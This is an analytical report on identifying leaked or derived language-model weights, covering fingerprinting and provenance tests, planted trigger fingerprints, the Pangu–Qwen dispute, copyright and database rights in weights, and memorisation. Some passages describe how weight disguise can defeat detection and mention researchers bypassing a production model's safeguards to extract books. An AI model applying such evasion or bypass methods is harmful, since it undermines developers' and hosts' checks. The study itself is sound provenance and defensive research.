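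The simplest measure of this is cosine similarity. It treats two lists of weights, a and b, as arrows and computes a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. HuRef, a method from 2024, compares products of certain weight matrices in this way. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder feature, the spread of the weights in each layer. It examines the four matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates the words of a text to one another. For each matrix, the method computes the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, rescales that sequence to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and correlates it with the same sequence from the other model. It then averages the four correlations.

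Both methods produce a score, and the tester has to decide which scores count as a match. *SELF* (2025), a method based on the singular values and eigenvalues of weight matrices, treats two models as related if the distance between them is below 24. A threshold chosen using one set of models may not suit another.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replace the score with a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models had started from independent random numbers. Their test relies on a symmetry. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements with their own rows of weights, and the order of the units has no effect on the answers. In two unrelated models, unit 1 of the first has no more in common with unit 1 of the second than with any other unit. The main version of the test works as follows:

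1. Take the same layer from both models. Pair each hidden unit in model A with a unit in model B so that the cosine similarities are as high as possible overall, using each unit once.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between the pairing and the natural order: r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's number in A and its partner's number in B.
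3. Convert r into a p-value, using t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.
4. Combine the p-values of all layers by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms.

Suppose a layer has five units. If units 1 to 5 of model A pair with units 1 to 5 of model B in that order, every difference d is 0 and r is 1. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 instead, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. A match across five units is weak evidence, but with thousands of units in each of 32 layers, even a partly preserved order is practically impossible by chance.

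The p-value is exact if the developer of model A trained it in one of the usual ways. A tester who flags a model only when the p-value is below one in a million will then wrongly flag, on average, one in a million unrelated models. This holds whatever data the models were trained on, and the tester does not have to trust whoever supplied model B.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, several below 10^−308, the limit of the number format. The unrelated pairs they list with Llama 2 7B had p-values from 0.16 to 0.88. They also trained two models on the same data with different random starts, and the test did not identify them as related. For the leaked miqu model and Llama 2 70B, the p-value was again below 10^−308, which confirms what Mistral's chief executive had said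 about miqu's origin.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the embedding table, which holds a list of n numbers for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Their method, MDIR, finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, and then the reordering of the n columns that comes closest to that rotation. A number c, the trace, measures the closeness and equals n for a perfect match. They estimate the p-value as

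p ≈ n! · exp(−c²/2)

where the factor n! allows for all the reorderings among which the method chose. In one experiment they discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model and trained a new one for a different vocabulary. In this model n is 896, and c reached 325.9. Half of c² is then about 53,105 and the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199, so p is about e^−47,906, or 10^−20,800. Early in the retraining c had been only 94.5. Half of its square, about 4,465, is less than 5,199, and the test found no relationship.

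They also compared MDIR with four other methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models for testing fingerprinting methods. The last column shows how many related models each method found when its threshold was set to wrongly identify 1% of the unrelated models as related.

| Method | What it compares | Related models found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Directions in which training would change the weights | 37.4% |
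| REEF | Internal signals that the same inputs produce | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| PDF (the method of Yoon and colleagues) | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Alignment of the embedding tables | 100% |

MDIR's developers ran this comparison themselves, and a perfect score on one benchmark does not guarantee a perfect score on others. A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for a large host.

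A tiny p-value shows that two models are related, but not how. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR cannot determine which of two relatives is closer to a third. Zhu and colleagues count two models as dependent if they descend separately from the same parent. If a host tested its whole collection against a leak such as miqu, the test would correctly flag every lawful descendant of Llama 2 70B as related. The host would then need to find out whether each one is closer to miqu than to Llama 2, which these tests do not show.

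### Comparing answers

If the suspect runs behind an API, the tester has only its answers. The test in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sends the same T short random prompts to the suspect and to its possible parent, and records the next token, a word or word fragment, that each produces. The measure of similarity is

μ = (number of prompts on which both give the same token) / T

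Unrelated models also agree quite often, so no fixed value of μ proves descent. The tester therefore computes the suspect's agreement, μᵢ, with each of several control models, which resemble the possible parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. A z-test then checks whether μ is significantly higher than each μᵢ. In its standard form, z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T), where m is the average of μ and μᵢ. The Holm–Bonferroni correction makes the thresholds stricter as the number of controls increases. The result is positive only if μ is significantly higher than every μᵢ.

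Suppose a suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 540. Then m is 0.58, z is about 3.6, and the p-value is about 0.00015. This is below 0.005 (0.05/10), the strictest threshold for ten controls, so the answer is yes.

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. Between 90% and 95% of its positive results were correct, and it detected 80% to 90% of the derived models. The first figure depends on how common derived models are in the collection. They made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger of the two benchmarks, a very different mixture from what a host would face when looking for copies of a single leak.

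The p-value here also supports a narrower conclusion than in the weight tests. It shows that the agreement is unusually high compared with the controls, which can happen without descent. Two medical models trained separately on similar texts may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general model. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared output probabilities. CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, from which it derives, than two independently trained models did.

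Rare knowledge can be better evidence of a model's origin than general similarity. Zhang and Goldstein describe a reported 2024 case in which people linked Llama3-V to the MiniCPM series by asking for the modern equivalents of ancient Chinese oracle bone inscriptions. Few developers would have trained a model on that material. The method depends on knowing which questions to ask, and perhaps only the original model's developer knows the best ones.

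Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the developer's private knowledge more systematically. Language models remember passages from late in their training slightly better than those from early on. Developers usually shuffle the passages, so an unrelated model has no reason to favour the later ones. The test takes a sample of passages x with their positions t in the original training run, obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each, and computes

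φ = Spearman correlation of log(P_suspect(x) / P_reference(x)) with t

The test uses an independent model as a reference to correct for some passages being easier to predict than others. If the developer shuffled the data, the p-value is exact, as in the weight test. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test uses many passages. It used 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models.

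Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo, and obtained a p-value of about 10^−8 or less in all but six cases. The test also strongly suggested that one Pythia model had been trained on a different version of its dataset than the one named in its documentation. If an API returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers. But the tester must know the order of the training data, which the developer of a closed model has strong reasons to keep secret.

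*Stemma* (2026) needs less information from the developer, but still requires the original model's scores for possible next tokens. The suspect model only has to return text. The test therefore suits a developer checking someone else's service, but a host without access to the original model could not run it.

### Marks planted by the developer

An output watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text. In the common scheme that Yoon and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and the software slightly favours green tokens as it writes. To check a text of N tokens, the developer counts the green ones, G, and computes

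z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

where γ is the share of green tokens expected without a watermark. If half the tokens are normally green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, z is about 4.2. The probability of this by chance is about 1 in 90,000.

This kind of watermark is of little use against leaked weights. The software that generates the text adds the pattern, so someone who runs the weights with other software can leave that step out. Kuditipudi and colleagues exclude such watermarks from the problem they study for this reason. They also cite research showing that further training often destroys watermarks in the weights themselves.

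A trained fingerprint is part of the weights. Before release, the developer alters the model so that certain unusual prompts, the triggers, produce set responses. The tester sends the triggers to the suspect and computes the share that still work:

survival rate = (triggers with the expected response) / (triggers sent)

The tester needs fewer triggers when an unrelated model is less likely to give the expected responses by accident. If such a model had a 1% chance of giving the expected response to any one trigger, and the triggers were independent, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on three out of three.

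*FPEdit* (2025), which plants natural-sounding triggers by editing selected weights, reports a false-positive rate of 0% on all the models tested. However, a test with no false positives can only set an upper limit on the true rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a false positive.

Trained fingerprints can identify which customer's copy leaked, as well as whose model it is, if the developer marked each early customer's copy differently. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) aims to make marking easier by generating the necessary weight changes from a text description. The developer still has to plant the mark before the leak and keep the triggers secret, because anyone who knows them can block them.

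### What changes to a model do to detection

Further training weakens the evidence slowly. Llemma, a mathematics model, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original amount, and the test by Zhu and colleagues still gave a p-value below 10^−308. Older measures are less reliable. In *SELF*'s comparison, HuRef missed some further-trained relatives of Llama 2 7B that the newer method found.

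A tester who can only query the suspect model needs more queries if the model has had heavy further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of early training data in an OLMo model after it had trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, but they needed 256 million tokens of queries and obtained only a p-value below 10^−4. Most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* kept their planted fingerprints after further training on a set of general instructions and a set of medical conversations.

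Compression barely affects fingerprints, because a tester can recover approximate weights from a compressed file and compare those. Only compressed files of miqu leaked, so Zhu and colleagues must have tested a version converted back from them, and it still unmistakably matched Llama 2. Planted fingerprints also survive rounding of the weights, almost perfectly in *FPEdit*.

Pruning, another form of compression, removes whole parts of a model. Zhang and Goldstein compared Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta had pruned to make it, and obtained a p-value of 10^−6,918. They also identified which 16 layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers came from.

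Merging models, whether by averaging their weights or combining whole layers, affects different tests differently. In *FPEdit*, the fingerprint's survival rate fell as the share of an unmarked model in the average rose. Comparing weights layer by layer works better on stacked models. SOLAR 10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24, with further training, and Zhang and Goldstein recovered that arrangement from the weights. The 120-layer model that wolfram built from miqu is a similar stack, so the method would probably recognise it.

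Published detection rates are least informative about deliberate disguise. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues fails if someone rearranges the weights in certain ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. They therefore designed a second test that compares how two connected parts of each layer line up, since a rearrangement should affect both parts alike. This test also works between models of different designs. It still found the relationship when they replaced single layers of a Llama 2 descendant and retrained them from scratch. However, its p-values have no mathematical guarantee. They behaved properly on 141 unrelated pairs, which is far too few to confirm an error rate of one in a million.

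Crudely disguising a model tends to damage it. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to a small Qwen model's embedding table. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, while c stayed at 99.8% of its maximum. In the query tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text. More careful disguise remains a problem. Zhang and Goldstein write that some combinations of changes might escape their method, while Nikolić and colleagues and *Stemma* assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. A host can treat a match as strong evidence that two models are related, but the lack of a match does not rule this out, because a skilled thief may have hidden the link.

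### False alarms on a large host

Suppose a repository host holds 2,000,000 models, 20 of which derive from one leaked model, and scans them all with a test that catches 95% of derived models. The test finds 19 of the 20. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 1,999,980.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
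| 1% | 19 | about 20,000 | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 19 | about 2,000 | about 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 19 | about 2 | about 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than 99 out of 100 flagged uploaders would have done nothing wrong. If the host removed every flagged model automatically, it would delete about 2,000 legitimate models to catch 19 leaked ones. Scanning for 100 different leaks would multiply the false alarms by about 100.

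Few methods can credibly claim a rate of one in a million. The benchmarks contain too few unrelated models to measure such a rate, so the claim must rest on a mathematical argument, as it does for the exact weight and training-order tests. MDIR's argument includes an approximation, but its results leave a lot of room for error. On LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein could move the threshold from 0.001 to 10^−125,105 without changing any classification.

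A host can also test in stages, using a quick score to reduce 2,000,000 models to about 2,000 and then applying an exact test to those. If the errors of the two tests were independent and the second wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a thousand, about two false alarms would remain. The second test might miss a few of the 19, and a person would still have to review the remaining models. MDIR needs little enough computation for this because it compares one pair of matrices at a time and does not run the model.

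If the leaked model was derived from a popular open model, thousands of the open model's lawful descendants may match the leaked one. These matches reflect shared ancestry rather than statistical error, so a lower threshold will not remove them.

### When the host has no reference

All of these tests compare the suspect model with reference information, which the host usually lacks for a leaked closed model because the developer has kept the weights, the training order and any planted triggers private. If the host compared an upload with every public model and found no match, that result would be equally consistent with an original model and a stolen one.

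The miqu case shows a limit of comparing a suspect model only with public ones. Zhu and colleagues could prove miqu's link to Llama 2 because Meta had published Llama 2, but this comparison did not identify the company that had retrained it. To establish from the weights that Mistral had done so, they would have needed Mistral's unpublished model.

Developers could supply fingerprints instead of weights. For a model with 48 layers, the method of Yoon and colleagues needs only 192 numbers, which nobody could use to rebuild or run the model. The host would get a score from such a small fingerprint but no exact p-value, so it is better suited to a first scan. A developer could also share a single matrix from one layer, which is useless for running the model but in principle enough for one step of the exact test. The developer might refuse, though, because this would reveal part of a trade secret.

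When developers supply the fingerprints, the host also depends on their honesty. A company could submit the fingerprint of a competitor's model, or of an open model it had only adapted, and claim every model that matched. *SELF* compares fingerprinting methods against attacks that include such false claims. One safeguard is for developers to register a dated digest of their weights before any dispute, so that a later fingerprint has to come from the registered files.

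A trusted third party could hold the reference and test suspect models for many hosts. This avoids giving the weights to every host, but the third party's servers would attract thieves. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest a more limited option: the developer discloses the training order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and an outsider reruns the test on those documents.

A developer can already download a publicly uploaded suspect model, compare it with its own in private and report a match. The host then receives a p-value that it cannot check, from a party with an interest in the result. A third party would be most useful here, because it could repeat the one disputed comparison without scanning the whole host.

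Secure computation would let the developer and the host obtain a result without showing each other their inputs. They could use a cryptographic protocol or the kind of protected hardware that Liu and Tsai describe for certifying which program ran. The computing overhead depends on the amount of calculation, so comparing one pair of matrices is more realistic than running both models in full. Hiding the inputs also makes it harder to notice that someone has entered the wrong weights, so the protocol would have to check them against digests registered beforehand. The developer would still need a reason to take part. For now, the most practical option seems to be for the developer to provide a fingerprint and for an independent party to test the few models that match it.

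### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen, 2025

Huawei published the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Days later, a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 14B while claiming to have trained it from scratch.

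Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and uses only some of them for each word. A developer can make such a model by copying parts of an ordinary one and training the result further, a process called upcycling. Yoon and colleagues alleged that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE this way. They compared the spread of its attention weights with that of the model it was allegedly copied from, and found four correlations that ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave very similar curves for several models with documented ancestry, including a mixture-of-experts model that the Qwen team had upcycled from one of its own.

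The accusation also concerned program code. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged that the code drew on other open-source work and said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy remained available.

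The notice in the code is weak evidence about the weights. Developers often reuse published code to run a model they trained themselves, and the licence may require them to keep the notice. Huawei's explanation is plausible on this point.

The correlation is harder to dismiss. The same method later found 99.2% of related models on LeaFBench at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it does detect ancestry. But it gives no exact p-value for a claim of descent. Yoon and colleagues did compute p-values for their correlations, but a standard test only checks whether two curves are correlated at all, and the curves of unrelated models commonly are. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927 by chance. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9, so the highest were not far from the disputed score. Yoon and colleagues also went well beyond their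 measurements in writing about misconduct and fabricated documentation.

Both models' weights were public, so anyone could have compared them with a stronger test. MDIR can detect upcycling. Zhang and Goldstein obtained a p-value of 10^−361,049 for the Qwen team's own upcycled model. They included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models but described its origin as unclear, and they warn that their method is "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity". Huawei could have supported its denial with training records, such as saved copies of the weights from the start of the run. A host that had received the accusation in July 2025 would have had good reason to order an exact test, but not to remove the model because of the correlation alone.

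### "Derived from" and "unlawfully obtained"

Proof that Pangu came from Qwen would not have made it unlawful to host. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 14B under Apache 2.0, which allowed Huawei to modify it and publish the result if it kept the required notices and said what it had changed. If HonestAGI was right, Huawei misdescribed its work and may have breached those conditions, but it would not have stolen anything, and adding the missing notices might have resolved any breach.

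Most matches on a repository host are of this kind, because developers publish open models so that others can build on them. A match with a secret model can be innocent too, for example if the developer licensed the model to the uploader.

A comparison can also miss a model that was obtained unlawfully. A model trained from scratch on stolen data matches no earlier model. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count distilled models as independent, so their test would also clear a model distilled without permission. A clean result therefore rules out only one way of obtaining a model unlawfully, and only for the reference models that the host has.

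After a match, the host has to find out who held the original, whether and on what terms its developer had published it by the upload date, and whether the uploader had separate permission. With miqu, a statistical test could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model descended from Llama 2, but only Mensch's statement confirmed that it was a leak.

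## Whether the developer owns copyright in the weights

Anlatan and Meta relied on copyright when they asked GitHub to act on their leaked models. Copyright is useful to a developer whose model has leaked because it binds everyone, including a host that has never dealt with the developer. But no court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have decided whether anyone owns copyright in weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent and considers protection unlikely.

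### The argument that weights have no author

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, make a detailed case against copyright in weights under American law. Its core runs as follows:

1. Copyright protects only expression that a human author created.
2. In training, software calculates the weights, and nobody chooses their values.
3. People do choose the data and the training method, but these choices only guide the calculation.
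4. The weights therefore have no human author, and copyright does not protect them.

Training is a long series of small corrections. The software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its error, L, and adjusts every weight, w. In the simplest version the adjustment is

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a step size that the developer sets. The developer also chooses the error measure, the model's design and the data. But no engineer decides that a particular weight should end up as 0.0127, or could explain afterwards why it did.

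The leading authority on human authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, among other reasons because the Act ties the length of copyright to the author's lifespan and treats machines as tools. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT*.

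The ruling does not settle a developer's claim. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. A developer would similarly argue that its engineers are the authors, that the training software is their tool, and that the company owns the result because the Act treats an employer as the author of what its employees create in their jobs.

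It is also unclear how much control a human author needs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over an AI system's output. The Office's earlier guidance compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison could apply equally to training. The 2025 report is about outputs, however. It describes models as code and numerical values but does not consider whether anyone owns the values.

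A pending case in Colorado may clarify the point. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney, and sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it (Mondaq, *When 600 prompts still arent enough*). In January 2026 the Office maintained that refining or curating an AI system's output is not enough for registration unless applicants limit the claim to their own contributions (The Fashion Law, *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, 2026). *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) described the case as still pending on 25 November.

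A win for Allen would help developers claim copyright in the weights, because they also adjust their instructions and try again until they like the result. It would not decide the question, because Allen judged how his picture looked, whereas engineers judge how well a model performs and do not care what the weights look like.

Another objection to copyright in the weights would apply even if they had a human author. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation from protection. A weight only affects a calculation. Changing 0.0127 to 0.0128 makes the calculation slightly different, rather than expressing the same idea in different words.

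### What a developer could reply

Developers have a good argument that weights are a computer program under the Act, which defines one as "a set of statements or instructions to be used directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a certain result. It does not matter that people cannot read weights, since in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

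Henderson and Lemley argue that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from anything a person wrote. This seems right, since a program needs an author to be protected by copyright, even if the definition may put weights in the same category as software.

A developer could instead rely on its choice of training data. American law protects an original selection or arrangement of material, even if the person who selected it owns none of it. The Copyright Office applied this rule in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with Midjourney images. According to the National Law Review, the Office excluded the individual images but kept the registration for the author's text and her selection and arrangement of text and images.

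The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that the selection of material in a compilation must show some creativity to be protected by copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically collecting and filtering internet material meets this standard. A hand-picked dataset might, but someone who copies leaked weights does not copy the dataset. The developer would have to show that its selection of documents survives in the weights in some recognisable form, and nobody has a general way of showing this. A developer would also hesitate to argue that its model contains a copy of its training data, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument.

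People are more closely involved in further training. Staff may write example answers, rank alternative answers or choose texts that give the model a particular political outlook. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the authorship of such a model as a question to be decided case by case. The written answers are probably protected as texts, but the software uses the same kind of correction to turn them into changes to the weights. The staff who write the answers do not choose those changes, just as the developer did not choose the original values.

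A merged model may be the best example of human selection. In one, wolfram chose which blocks of layers from Mistral's leaked miqu model to stack, and in what order. A person made that arrangement, whereas nobody arranged the numbers inside each layer. A court might still treat the arrangement as a purely technical choice. If it didn't, wolfram could have a better claim to the arrangement than Mistral has to the weights, even though wolfram openly built the model from a leak.

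Under current law, an American court would probably reject copyright in the weights of an ordinary large model. The argument that weights are functional looks stronger than the argument that they lack a human author, because *Thaler* did not resolve the claim a developer would make.

### European copyright and the database right

In EU law, a work, including a computer program, must be its author's own intellectual creation, which requires free and creative choices. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a 2024 blog post, identifies three obstacles to copyright in weights: they are numbers and not text in a programming language, no programmer controls their values, and they are functional. It treats the third as the hardest to overcome, because the Court of Justice held in *BSA* that expression dictated by technical function is not original.

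The Court's ruling in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) supports the same conclusion. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* explains that copyright in a program does not extend to its functionality, programming language or data file formats. Anyone may therefore write software that reads a developer's weight files, though the ruling does not directly decide who owns the numbers in them.

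The EU also has a database right, which has no equivalent in the United States and requires no creativity. It protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or re-using a substantial part of the contents.

A database must be a collection of independent items, arranged systematically, that people can access individually. Software can retrieve one weight from a file, but the number means almost nothing by itself. The Wolters Kluwer post relies on the *Verlag Esterbauer* judgment, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a topographical map can be a database and looked at the value of extracted material to anyone interested in it. A developer could use that approach to argue that larger pieces of the file, such as layers, are independent items, since wolfram and others take layers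 from one model and use them in another.

The investment test is harder to pass. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing material, but not on creating new material. Suppose a developer spends 50 million euros on computing power for training and 200,000 euros on checking and storing the finished weights. If training creates the weights, only the 200,000 euros can count, and a court would have to decide whether that sum is substantial.

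The post answers that training collects and organises information that already exists in the data. This stretches the distinction a long way. The weights did not exist before training, and on the same reasoning almost any calculation would count as collecting existing numbers. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* also considers the database right arguable, so the claim is not fanciful, but a host should not assume that it would succeed.

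The EU database right is available only to makers based in the EU. Mistral, a French company, could try to use it against copies of miqu. Meta could not use it for the original LLaMA unless an EU company in its group had made the investment. If the right applied, it could cover derived models that contain a substantial part of the original weights. Further training might start a new 15-year term if it involved a substantial new investment.

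### The British rule on computer-generated works

British law seems to fit weights much better. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who makes the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. The Act defines such a work as one with no human author and protects it for 50 years. A developer that gathers the data, writes the training code and pays for the machines has clearly made those arrangements. The weights could count as a literary work because the Act defines writing to include any form of notation or code.

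But a literary work must also be original. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023) that an original work must be its author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a work with no human author can meet that standard. Either the developer's arrangements can take the place of human creativity, or section 9(3) protects very little. The courts have rarely applied the section and have not resolved this conflict.

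India has a similar rule, under which the author is the person who causes the work to be created. In August 2026 its Copyright Office interpreted this as the person responsible for the work's origin, according to The Indian Express' *AI can create a work, but can it be its author?*. The Office still rejected Thaler's application, in which he had declined to name himself as the author in place of his AI system. A developer would name itself as the author, but the Indian decision does not bind a British court.

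In December 2024 the British government began consulting on whether to abolish section 9(3), its rule on who owns computer-generated works. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the section unchanged, and abolishing it would require further legislation. For now, a developer has a better argument for owning copyright in the weights in the UK than in the United States, but the argument could still fail.

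The UK also kept a database right after leaving the EU, with a similar investment test. For databases made since the start of 2021, the right generally protects only makers based in the UK, so Mistral could not use it for miqu.

### A Chinese judgment on model parameters

In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that Yiruike had unlawfully used the architecture and parameters of a model belonging to its competitor Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin had launched a video effect in June 2020 that turned users into comic characters, and Yiruike launched a similar effect less than two months later. The court compared the two companies' models and found them highly similar, and Yiruike did not produce evidence that it had developed its own.

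The court decided the case on unfair competition grounds, emphasising Douyin's investment and the commercial advantage that the model gave it. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) presents the case as a ruling that copyright does not protect the model. However, the official summary translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* describes only an unfair competition claim. The case shows that a developer can win without relying on copyright in the parameters, but it does not show that the court considered such copyright and rejected it.

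### What a host should make of a copyright notice

A developer may not own copyright in model weights, so a copyright takedown notice that covers only weights may have no legal basis. Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA did not lead to a ruling on this question. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest its requests. A host cannot settle the question itself, and the weights may be a trade secret even if nobody owns copyright in them.

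The host can, however, ask which files the developer claims and what kind of right it relies on. A leaked package often contains several things that copyright treats differently:

| Part of the package | Likely copyright position |
|---|---|
| Weights | Unsettled, and doubtful in the United States |
| Code that runs or trains the model | Usually protected if people wrote it |
| Manuals, model cards and other documentation | Usually protected as text |
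| Model architecture and training methods | Not protected as such |
| A short file of settings, such as the number of layers | Probably too little creative expression to protect |

Copyright in code also depends on human authorship, so code that an AI system wrote without enough human control has the same problem as weights. The developer has a much stronger claim to code that people wrote, which was the advantage of Anlatan's complaint about the "hydra_node" folder. But removing the code may not stop anyone from using the model, because other programs can usually load the same weights.

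In the United States, the developer generally has to apply for registration before it can sue over a domestic work. *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* (Gatto, 2026) points out that applicants normally deposit a copy, at least part of which becomes public. This is awkward for a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. A host can ask for the registration and check what it covers, because a registration for source code is little evidence of copyright in the weights. Copyright can exist without registration, so the lack of a registration does not by itself show that the developer's claim is false.

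### Why a licence may not bind strangers

Most licences on public models are copyright licences in form. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4% of the 500 leading models in its sample have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, and another 17.8% have customised licences that include acceptable-use rules. A copyright owner can enforce such a licence against strangers because copying requires permission, which a stranger who ignores the conditions does not have. Without copyright in the weights, the licence is at most a contract.

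Suppose a developer gives a researcher a model on condition that she does not share it. She uploads it to a repository host, and a student downloads it without seeing the terms. If copyright protects the weights, the developer may have a claim against both the researcher and the student, and possibly against the host. If it does not, the developer can sue the researcher for breach of contract, but not the student or the host, because neither agreed to the terms.

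The original LLaMA leak was close to this example. Meta's approved applicants had accepted a non-commercial licence, but people who downloaded the files through the 4chan link had not. Including a copy of the licence in the same folder would not necessarily have bound them, because a contract requires some form of acceptance.

A host can still be bound by terms that it accepts itself. For example, an inference host that downloads a model from the developer's own page may first have to click to agree to the licence. Even then, enforcement is uncertain in the United States, where some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. As of the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use.

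If the host's contract with the uploader lets the host remove material when someone disputes the uploader's right to share it, the host can take down leaked weights without first deciding whether anyone owns copyright in them.

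## Protected works and personal data inside the weights

Whoever owns a model's weights, the weights may contain other people's copyright works and personal data.

### How a model memorises its training data

In training, a language model mostly learns grammar, facts and common phrases. If a text appears many times in the data, training can also fit the weights to its exact wording. The model has then memorised the text and can reproduce passages without access to the original. Image models can memorise pictures in a similar way.

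Memorised text exists only as probabilities that the model's weights produce, so nobody would find the words by opening the file. A model that gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.98 will produce the whole passage with a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36%. A model that has never seen the passage might average 0.3 per token, and 0.3^50 is less than one in 10^26. Long exact matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation.

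The amount of protected text a model memorises varies greatly between models and works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely. Given the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, it could produce nearly the whole book. In *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, sometimes reproduced entire books almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

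Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had used Stable Diffusion to generate 175 million pictures from the captions of heavily duplicated training images. They found only about a hundred near copies of those training images.

### Books released by further training

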